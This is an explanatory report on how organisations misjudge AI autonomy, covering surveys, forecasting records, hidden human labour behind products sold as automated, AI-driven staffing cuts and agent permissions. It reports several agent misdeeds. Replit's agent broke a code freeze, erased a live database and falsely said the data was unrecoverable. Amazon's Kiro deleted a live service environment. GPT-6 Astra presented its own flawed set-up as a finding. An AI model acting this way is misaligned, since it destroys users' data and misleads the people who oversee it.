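The share of companies with unsupervised AI is 7% in one survey and more than half in another, mainly because the questions differ. In Avanade's survey, 56% said their robotic process automation, meaning software that repeats set steps, could run without routine review, so even a payroll script that follows fixed rules would count. HFS Research's 7% includes only companies where AI has high autonomy in critical workflows. A large company with a chatbot that nobody checks and a credit department that checks everything could truthfully count as having unsupervised AI in the first survey but not in the second.

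The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion. EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, polled 500 business leaders in the US technology industry in February and defined autonomous AI as highly independent systems that can learn and perform any intellectual task at or above human level. By that definition, the refund agent would not be autonomous even if the retailer removed every reviewer. EY found that 97% of the technology executives considered pursuing such AI a high or essential priority, which reflects their ambitions. The same executives reported that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. EY sells advice on managing AI, so it too benefits if companies worry about this.

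The results also depend on who answered. Avanade's respondents described their own teams, while executives in HFS Research's survey described whole enterprises. TeamViewer asked what people would trust AI to do, and people may say they would trust it with a task even if they have no such system at work. Its survey also seems to be about two years old, and the models of late 2024 were much weaker than today's.

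None of these surveys measures overestimation. That requires a manager's estimate of how often a system is right and a measurement of how often the same system is right when nobody corrects it. At the retailer, the executive's estimate is 98% and the measured rate is 94%, an overestimate of four percentage points. A survey can provide the estimate at best, and most of these did not collect it.

The fact that leaders let AI run also doesn't show that they trust it. In Avanade's 2025 survey of more than 4,000 IT and business leaders at mid-sized companies, 96% used AI to guide decisions but only 26% fully trusted its outputs (Jenkins-Smalley, *Insight to Impact*). In the 2026 survey, more than half said their AI could act without routine review, but 87% wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control it, and 45% believed that their people used its output without checking whether it was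 accurate or suitable. Many of these leaders seem to know that they are checking too little. They may be under pressure to cut costs or keep up with competitors, or perhaps nobody ever decided how much checking there should be. Such an organisation has a serious problem, but it has not necessarily overestimated its AI.

### The evidence that people expect too little of AI

If leaders do overestimate their own systems, they differ from most people who have forecast AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd reckons that someone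 who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

Some of the misses were very large. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also expected 23% on a test of competitive programming by the end of 2026, but models had passed 50% a year before that. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion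 in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for having forecast too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's estimates often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. Todd also had not fully appreciated how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that doubles deserves more attention than it tends to get.

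This record is a reason to doubt the argument that the reviewers should stay because AI cannot do the work. Anthropic's argument for a deployment overhang is another. The outsiders who dismissed AI company leaders' predictions as hype turned out to be further from the truth than the leaders were. A manager who tried a refund agent in 2025 and found it hopeless has learned little about one built on a current model. Caution also means that ten thousand customers wait longer for their money each month, and that staff spend their days approving proposals, 96% of which need no change.

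But Todd's comparison mostly covers test scores and revenue. The forecasters did better on wider effects, since most of them did not expect large changes in GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Only 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but a much smaller surprise than the mathematics.

### Results on ordinary work

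Few jobs resemble a mathematics test, and Epoch AI has been trying AI on its own staff's work. In the test by Hong, no model met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, using the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

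That does not mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing the staff. Hong and colleagues suggest the points may have come from the easier criteria, and say they would have rejected or sent back all of those tasks if a person had submitted them. Somebody still has to find and fix each mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the finished report would have had no reason to suspect that the set-up was at fault.

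The same tests also provide evidence of rapid progress. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, which still fell short on about five projects in six.

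In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. In their first round of testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues have a stake in their outlook, because the article announces a new research organisation built around it, but Epoch's tests also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgment.

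Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts drawn from benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can finish. Benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Part of the reason may be that staff hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Todd counts one of the forecasts that Naam criticises, the scenario *AI 2027*, among the most accurate, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

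### How both errors can be true at once

Todd's forecasters were estimating the best score that any model will reach by some date, but the retailer's executive needs to know how many refunds one particular agent will get wrong this month if nobody checks it. That agent may run on a cheaper or older model than the one that set the record. The executive also needs higher reliability. An 80% success rate on a long task is impressive for a model, but a refund desk that was right 80% of the time would make 2,000 mistakes a month.

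Someone can make both errors about the same system. Suppose the executive guessed a year ago that a refund agent would by now be right 85% of the time without help. The agent has reached 94%, so the executive underestimated the progress of AI. Today the executive reads 98% on the dashboard and overestimates the agent by believing it needs no reviewers. Last year's underestimate may make the executive more confident in this mistaken belief.

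The refund desk also has work on both sides of the divide that Kapoor and colleagues describe. Anyone can check the courier's records to see whether the goods came back in time. It is harder to establish whether a kettle arrived cracked or the customer cracked it, and nobody may ever find out. An agent could improve quickly at checking dates while the retailer had no good way to tell whether it was improving at judging who caused the damage. The retailer would not see this difference in an average across both tasks.

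A later version of the agent could still prove the executive right. If the developer's next version reaches 98% unaided, it will make 200 wrong proposals a month instead of 600, and the retailer could then remove the reviewers and have no more wrong refunds than it has now. To know this, the retailer would have to measure the agent's proposals before anyone corrected them. With reviewers still catching two-thirds of the mistakes, the dashboard would show about 99%, and an executive who took that for the agent's own score would be overestimating the agent again.

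## Systems sold as autonomous that depend on hidden human work

The retailer could count its reviewers' 400 corrections because the reviewers are its own staff. It would have more trouble if the people correcting the agent worked for the developer. Suppose the developer pays contractors to look over the agent's proposals before the refund desk sees them, and last month they turned 500 wrong proposals into right ones. The retailer would still count 600 wrong proposals and put the agent's unaided reliability at 94%. The true figure would be

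(9,400 − 500) / 10,000 = 89%.

The retailer would have made a sincere mistake. The developer's managers would have lied if they knew about the contractors and still advertised an agent that needs no human help. But the developer's salesperson might never have heard of the contractors, and the retailer's executive might repeat the salesperson's figure to the board in good faith. Only the first person has to know that the claim is false. Someone who passes on a figure without checking it isn't lying, but could have asked where it came from.

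### Ghost work

*Ghost Work*, a 2019 book by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, named this kind of labour. It describes people who label images, screen posts and settle cases that software cannot, usually for a small payment per task, while the customer assumes that a computer did everything. In one example, Uber's app sometimes asks drivers for a selfie. If the software cannot match it to the photo on file, an on-demand worker, possibly on another continent, decides whether the two show the same person. Gray and Suri expect such work to persist because each advance in automation creates new tasks that still need people.

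Their main concern is the workers, who often have low pay and little security. But buyers can't tell from the finished result who produced it, so they credit the software with all the work. This problem arises only with work that continues while the system is running. Contractors who correct the refund agent's proposals today inflate the retailer's estimate, but people who labelled its training data two years ago do not, because the agent would keep what it learned if they all left.

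### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, which used speech recognition to take drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, it told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined these claims in a January 2025 order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*.

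The SEC found that the first version of Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, needed a person for every order. Software turned the customer's speech into text, and an off-site worker, in the Philippines or India for example, read the text and entered the order. A newer version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

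Presto could report rates above 95% because it counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. A restaurant manager might find that figure useful for seeing how often the crew was interrupted. But it was worthless as a measure of what the software could do unaided, because the first version always needed human help.

In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was telling investors about accuracy above 95% when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered Presto's stock took the published rates to mean that no person anywhere had been involved, and learned otherwise only from a November 2023 filing. By then Presto knew that the SEC was investigating. The analyst's mistake came from a term that Presto's executives knew was misleading.

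Until September 2022, all of Presto's installed units ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, and Presto published Hi Auto's completion rates without verifying them. Presto's executives knew that people supported Hi Auto's system to some extent, but according to the SEC they did not know in detail how much. The SEC found that Presto had no adequate basis for saying that those units eliminated human order taking. It did not find that Hi Auto's figures were false.

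Presto accepted an order to commit no further violations, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, and the SEC said it had considered the company's financial condition. One of the provisions Presto violated requires only negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to deceive. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had acquired its assets and would continue the business as a private company.

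### Nate's purchases

The charges over the shopping app Nate describe a more deliberate deception. Nate let shoppers buy an item from any online store with a single tap, and was supposed to use AI to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors it could do this "without human intervention", except in unusual cases where the AI failed. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the share of purchases that Nate automated was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand.

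Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the data was a trade secret. If so, most of Nate's employees, like its customers, did not know the rate, and a support worker who wrongly told a shopper that AI had placed the order would have believed it. Saniger raised more than $40 million, partly on the strength of such claims about AI.

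Nate also shows how fragile a service can be when the buyer doesn't know who is doing the work. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that Saniger came under scrutiny after a natural disaster struck the Philippines. The disaster would not have affected software running in a data centre elsewhere.

These were allegations when prosecutors announced them, and Saniger was presumed innocent. Each of the two counts carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The SEC filed a parallel civil case.

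### Air AI and the buyer's own labour

Presto and Nate paid for the hidden work themselves, but Air AI, which sold software for making sales and customer service calls, allegedly left much of it to its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sued the company in August 2025. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes marketing that promised an AI able to do a full-time agent's whole job with "zero management". The FTC alleged that some buyers never received the calling software, and that those who did had to write answers in advance to every question a caller might ask.

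One buyer spent months preparing a test agent to answer questions about a few housing floor plans. It read stage directions aloud, hung up on people and made up answers to questions the buyer had not scripted. Someone who saw only a polished demonstration of such a system could not tell how much of its apparent skill came from the script.

Hidden work was a small part of the FTC's case against Air AI. The FTC mainly alleged that the company misled small businesses about how much they would earn and then refused the refunds it had guaranteed, taking roughly $19 million. Air AI and its owners later agreed to a proposed settlement. It sets a judgment of $18 million, suspends all but $50,000 because they could not pay, and bans them from selling business opportunities.

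### Agent washing

A vendor can overstate a system's autonomy without hiding any workers. In 2025 the technology research and advisory firm Gartner warned of "agent washing", the rebranding of existing products such as chatbots and robotic process automation as AI agents without substantial new abilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents sold genuine ones. The exact number depends on what counts as an agent.

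If the retailer bought a relabelled rules program, the program would probably do well at checking delivery dates against the policy's limit of about 30 days. It would do badly with a customer who writes that the kettle "sort of works but smells of burning", because nobody wrote a rule for that. A retailer expecting an agent would not have kept enough staff for such messages. The old software might be good at its job, and a fixed script is better than an agent for paying wages on a Friday, but planning around abilities the software doesn't have causes harm.

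According to the charges against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, the company used both human contractors and bots. Saniger allegedly told people that Nate did not use bots, which he called "dumb bots", and then in autumn 2021 had engineers build some to help the contractors with the holiday rush.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's robotaxis are a harder case because the software does drive the car. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who might supply a fact or suggest a path. The company says that its cars remain in control throughout and can reject the advice, and that its assistants do not watch cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

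Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty, so the assistants could not be driving them all. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they are never idle. But these figures don't show how often the cars need help. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts seconds, and at ten seconds each there would be time for about ten on every ride.

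Waymo knows exactly how many requests for help its cars send to remote assistants, but declines to publish the number. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) calls it a trade secret and argues that the raw number is a poor measure of performance because the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Markey had asked seven self-driving companies for this figure, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, says all seven refused to give it. The report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy even if nobody steers the cars remotely. Tesla's operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

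Waymo's use of "autonomous" is accurate by the engineering definition. At Level 4 of the car industry's scale, a vehicle does all the driving within set areas or conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails. It can still ask people for advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers, and a trucker who phones a dispatcher about a closed road is still driving. The comparison would be weaker if the trucks needed help at every junction to tell whether the light was red.

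*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an error by a remote assistant in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent the assistant a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. Nobody was hurt. Markey's office questioned whether the assistant had an American driving licence, since Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local one. But the NTSB places the assistant in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against the overseas staff. It does show that a human answer can decide what the car does next, and that the car's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the error.

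Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human assistant for confirmation first. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that robotaxis were blocking one another, which is difficult to fix if assistants treat each car as a separate problem. An average of 43 cars per assistant is a poor guide to how well assistants can cope when many cars need help at once.

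Whether human support makes the word "autonomous" false depends on what happens when the support is missing. Presto's first version could not have taken any orders without its off-site workers. According to Waymo, its cars should keep driving or pull over safely without their assistants, so it is fair to say that the cars drive themselves. That does not mean the service needs no people, because a car that pulls over whenever it is unsure may be safe but does not get its passenger to the destination. Waymo has not published the figure comparable to the refund agent's 94%, which would be the share of rides its cars could finish safely and on a reasonable route with every assistant logged off.

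Waymo's driverless taxis also rely on workers who don't affect how well the cars drive. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that contractors park, charge and clean the fleet, which had grown to over 3,800 cars by September 2026, at depots with about 70 workers each. The cost of running a driverless taxi includes these workers' labour.

### What a buyer should ask a vendor to show

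A buyer can borrow good questions from Markey's letter and from an investment bank that questioned Presto about its supplier in August 2023. The retailer could put these to the developer of its refund agent:

- In what share of cases did no person, at any company, touch the result? The developer should define the figure in writing and include contractors and suppliers' staff, whom Presto's rate left out.
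- How does the agent perform on our own past requests with your staff locked out? Accuracy on last month's 10,000 would show whether the 94% was really 89%.
- How many support staff are on duty, where are they, and what customer data do they see? The retailer also needs the longest waiting time, because the average would have hidden San Francisco's backlog.
- What does the agent do if nobody answers? Holding a refund until morning is very different from guessing.
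- What must our own people write, update or check to keep it working? Air AI's customers found this out after paying.
- Which parts come from another company, have you tested that company's figures yourselves, and could you continue without it?

A developer may say that the answers to some of these questions are confidential, which proves little by itself. Saniger allegedly cited confidentiality to conceal that Nate's automation did not exist, but Waymo has also cited it, and passengers can see that its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. The retailer can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or ask for an independent audit, like the one Waymo commissioned of its remote assistance in 2025, which covered whether the assistants were advising rather than driving. If the developer refuses both, the retailer can still insist, before signing the contract, on a trial with the developer's staff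 locked out.

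## How belief in AI autonomy shapes staffing and permissions

A retailer that skips such a trial still has to decide how many reviewers to keep and what its refund agent may do alone. An executive who still thinks the dashboard's 98% is the agent's score without reviewers will expect that removing them won't cause extra mistakes.

Let C be what the reviewers cost each month, and w the average cost of a wrong refund to the retailer and the customer together. Removing the reviewers saves C and adds 400 wrong refunds, so it is worthwhile only if

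C > 400w.

An executive who believes the 98% figure assumes that the reviewers prevent no errors, when they actually prevent 400, and so would remove them however little they cost. But the mistake changes the decision only if the cost of the reviewers, C, is less than the cost of the errors they prevent, 400w. If the reviewers cost more than that, a well-informed executive would remove them too. A company can therefore hold a false belief about its AI and cut staff without the belief having caused the cut, which complicates most of the evidence on AI and staffing.

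### Cuts made in anticipation

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a Babson College professor who studies how companies adopt technology, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), a press release from the Return on AI Institute, the advisory firm they founded, reports that nearly 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected gains from AI. Only 2% had made large job cuts tied to AI they had put to use.

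The "thirty times" in the title comes from comparing 60% with 2%, which is not quite fair. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the report as counting "actual or planned" reductions in the 60%, apparently of any size, whereas the 2% covers only large ones. A company that let three people go after its AI took over their work would not be counted in the 2%. A later article by Davenport and two co-authors describes the 60% as companies that had laid people off or reduced hiring with a stated connection to AI. The true ratio is probably smaller than thirty, but unless the survey is badly wrong, cuts made in anticipation of AI are common.

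ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* notes that Scaled Agile, which sells a system for reorganising companies around AI, sponsors the institute. The sponsorship gives the institute a reason to recommend training and better measurement, which it does, but less reason to exaggerate how many companies have frozen hiring.

An organisation can freeze hiring before the AI works without overestimating any system in use. If reviewers leave the refund desk from time to time and the developer expects its next version to reach 98% without human help, the retailer might reasonably leave the empty posts unfilled. The plan fails if the new version is late, because fewer people will be there to check the requests, which will still arrive at about 480 each working day.

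Forecasts of job cuts due to AI have so far been too high, even though Todd's comparison of forecasts with results showed that most people expected too little of AI. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents to the firm's 2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations over the next year, but only 14% of the 2026 respondents said that it had. Two-thirds of the 2026 respondents reported little or no change. Even so, 39% now expect reductions in the coming year. Some of the shortfall may come from companies that found their AI good enough to replace people but chose to do more work instead.

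Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were trying or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Reductions were about as common among companies that reported high returns from the technology as among those that reported modest gains or losses.

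If companies mostly cut staff after seeing a system do the work, those with good returns should have cut more often than the rest. They cut at the same rate, which is evidence that results did not drive the cuts. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion of Gartner's Helen Poitevin that reductions "do not create return". Only about 70 companies in the sample had made no reductions, the executives judged their own returns, and the rates don't measure the size of each cut. Poitevin told Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, that the layoffs looked like a one-time exercise "in small amounts". Such cuts might not show up in a company's returns, whether or not they were wise.

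### What companies say afterwards

Organisations that have already cut jobs provide better evidence of mistaken belief. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* (Hoque, Davenport and Scade) cites a survey of 600 human resources leaders whose organisations had made AI-driven layoffs in the year to February 2026. Of these leaders, 55% said the layoffs were not worthwhile because AI needed more human oversight than they had expected, so they had in effect overestimated its autonomy. Nearly a quarter said their organisations had decided on the layoffs without first testing the business case, and 54% said they would have made better decisions if they had understood more about what AI could do.

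Just 8.4% reported that the restructuring had lived up to its promises and that they would repeat it. This figure slightly understates satisfaction, because it excludes anyone who was satisfied with the result but would change some detail next time. HR leaders may also judge the cuts more harshly because they deal with the complaints and the rehiring, and may not have chosen the cuts themselves. It is also easier to tell a surveyor that the AI needed more oversight than expected than to admit that it was an excuse to save money.

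Many companies have rehired for roles they cut. HRD reports that in research by Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. EMARKETER's *AI rehiring trend reinforces the value of human oversight for brands* cites the recruitment firm Robert Half's finding that 32% of American hiring managers had eliminated a role mainly because of AI and later hired for the same or a similar one.

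The Robert Half figure is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's 14%, because it implies that at least 32% of managers had cut a role because of AI. Both could be right, since a manager can cut a post and refill it without changing the company's total headcount. But the 32% is a share of all hiring managers, including those who cut nothing, so it doesn't measure how often such cuts fail. To measure that, Robert Half would also need to report how many managers cut a role and left it closed.

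### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 human agents. It based the claim on the chatbot's first month of live use. By its own account, the chatbot had handled two-thirds of customer service chats, and customers were about as satisfied with it as with staff.

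*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna stopped hiring and boasted that AI had let it shed more than a thousand employees. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs people do. Three months later he said Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again, because cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was lower quality.

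Klarna did not publish figures showing how far quality fell, but an outside test suggests where the trouble may have been. Gergely Orosz, who writes about the technology industry, tried the chatbot in 2024 and found that it recited the company's help pages accurately and then quickly passed him to a person. He described it as a filter in front of customer support. It could handle a very large number of easy questions, and Klarna could fairly say that 700 people used to answer them. But that figure is weak evidence of how well the chatbot serves customers whose questions are not in the help pages, and they may be the ones who most need an answer.

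The reversal was also smaller than the headlines implied. In May 2025 Klarna had two freelance agents in a pilot, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company still would not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelancers for its outsourced customer service. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, Siemiatkowski envisaged AI providing basic support for everyone, with human staff as a premium option. Klarna seems to still believe that AI can handle routine questions, but no longer that customers would accept having no human to talk to.

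### Commonwealth Bank's 2,000 calls

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia brought in an AI chatbot to handle simple enquiries, and at the end of July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs. The bank supported the decision with a measurement showing that the chatbot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed this. Its members reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and within weeks the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised to the 45 staff.

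Even if calls had fallen as the bank said, the drop would not clearly justify the decision. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week work 1,710 hours in total, so 2,000 calls would fill that time only if each lasted about 51 minutes. The staff may have had other duties that the chatbot also took over, but the drop in ordinary calls alone would have freed far fewer than 45 people.

It is unclear whether the bank's managers believed their own figure. The union called it "an outright lie". If it was a mistake, the bank overestimated how well it knew what its system was doing, as the retailer's director did with the dashboard. If the bank already wanted to cut 45 jobs, it might also have checked a convenient figure less carefully.

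The bank is still pursuing AI. ITPro reports that it signed a multi-year partnership with OpenAI aimed at preventing fraud and personalising its services. But the bank lost some knowledge when Kathryn Sullivan, one of the 45, chose not to return. She had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's answers.

### Ford's cameras and engineers

When Ford ranked best among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's June 2026 survey of the problems buyers report with new cars, its executives admitted an earlier mistake. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had wrongly thought that giving its design requirements to AI would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, quoted in Dar's *Ford rehired veteran engineers after AI fell short on quality*, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems"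 without getting the results it wanted.

Jacobs, in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers*, attributes Ford's problems with AI to the departure of experienced engineers. Much of what they knew about which designs tend to fail existed only in their heads, so it never reached the data Ford used to train its AI. Ford's managers had overlooked human work that the system depended on.

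Ford has added about 350 veteran engineers over three years, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). They hold compulsory weekly design reviews, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools.

EMARKETER describes the specialists Ford added as engineers whom the company had replaced with AI, but Ford has not said that. Ford told Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Many had worked at Ford before, though they could have left for other reasons. Ford's case is good evidence that a company relied too much on AI, because its own executives said so, but poor evidence that it dismissed people as a result.

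It is also unclear how much the veterans contributed to the better rating. Ford (2026) also credits a 2023 reorganisation, the replacement of about two-thirds of senior leaders in engineering, supply chain and manufacturing, earlier work with suppliers, and much more software testing. Recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, but its quality problems were partly due to pandemic shortages and poorly coordinated departments. Ford's executives have not said what tests they ran before relying on AI.

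Ford still uses AI for a great deal of checking. Engineers use more than 100,000 AI-driven tests to recheck vehicle software after each change, and more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants inspect things like hose and electrical connections. When the camera system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it before the part moves on. This arrangement requires much less of the AI than Ford's managers once did.

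### From staffing to permissions

Organisations often grant permissions to AI agents without the budget process and record that staffing decisions usually involve. An administrator can connect an agent to a live database in a few minutes, and nobody may think about it again until the agent changes something. Executives' expectations also favour granting more permissions. In a separate Gartner survey of chief executives and other business leaders, reported by Angelo, about a third expected autonomous AI to help people make decisions, and another 27% expected it to make decisions with little or no human involvement.

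Two incidents in 2025 show how an agent can end up with more access than the people in charge intended. In both, it is easy to confuse what the agent did, what its access allowed it to do, and what people believed would stop it.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software business community SaaStr, used it to build an app and posted about the experience on the social network X as it happened.

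1. The agent wrote the app's code and worked directly on its live database, the one that held real records. Replit did not at that time automatically keep a separate copy for development.
2. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, by telling the agent about it. The database by then held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.
3. During the freeze the agent ran a query that came back empty. It then ran a command that changes the structure of a database, and the command erased the records.
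4. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent produced a message saying that it had "panicked" and broken an explicit instruction. It also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.
5. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

The "panic" does not explain the agent's action, because a language model asked to account for an action writes a plausible account that may not be accurate. There is no more reason to believe it than the false claim about recovery. The record of commands is better evidence, and it shows that the agent could alter the live database at any time, including during the freeze, even though Lemkin had withdrawn its permission to make changes.

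Lemkin had good evidence that the agent did not always do as he asked, since he had complained in the days before the deletion that it invented data and gave false reports. He still relied on the instruction, partly because the product offered nothing stronger, and said afterwards that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such tools. Replit made the more serious misjudgement by selling the service to people who could not write software themselves and had no reason to know that an instruction was their only protection. Amjad Masad, its chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit then began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and to build a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

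### Kiro and the cost-reporting service

In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, first reported the 13-hour outage that Medsker and Virmani discuss, which happened in December 2025 and involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, what they are spending. Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but it was working with an engineer's own access and no second person had to approve the change, so nothing stopped it from deleting and rebuilding the environment the service ran in.

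In its published reply, Amazon blamed the engineer's overly broad access and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It said the interruption affected a single service in one of its two mainland China regions, and that it had received no customer enquiries. But a senior AWS employee quoted by the newspaper said that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon denied that any such event had affected AWS.

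The two accounts agree on nearly everything that happened but differ over how to describe the cause. Amazon is right that narrower access would have prevented the outage, but its comparison with other tools is less convincing. A script would have deleted the environment only if someone had written it to do so, and an engineer could have deleted it by hand but might have looked for a smaller repair. When the team let an agent use an engineer's access, it assumed the agent would be as careful as an engineer. The lack of a second approval seems to have mattered too, since Amazon has now made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

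| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Erased a live database, then gave false information about recovery | Deleted and rebuilt the environment of a live service |
| What its access let it do | Change the live database at any time | Whatever the engineer's overly broad role allowed |
| What people relied on to stop it | An instruction in the conversation | Kiro's habit of asking first, and the limits they thought the role had |
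| What the company changed | Separated development data from live data | Required peer review for access to live systems |

In both incidents, people mainly misjudged the safeguards between the agent and a live system, rather than the agent's programming skill. A manager can make this mistake even when they know the agent's exact error rate.

Suppose a retailer suspends refunds for a day while it changes its bank, and tells its AI agent not to pay anyone. If the payment system still accepts the agent's requests, the suspension depends on the model following that instruction every time. If the model followed it for 99% of that day's 480 requests, it would still pay about five customers. Blocking payments in the payment system would stop all of them, however the model behaved.

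### Other reasons for the same decisions

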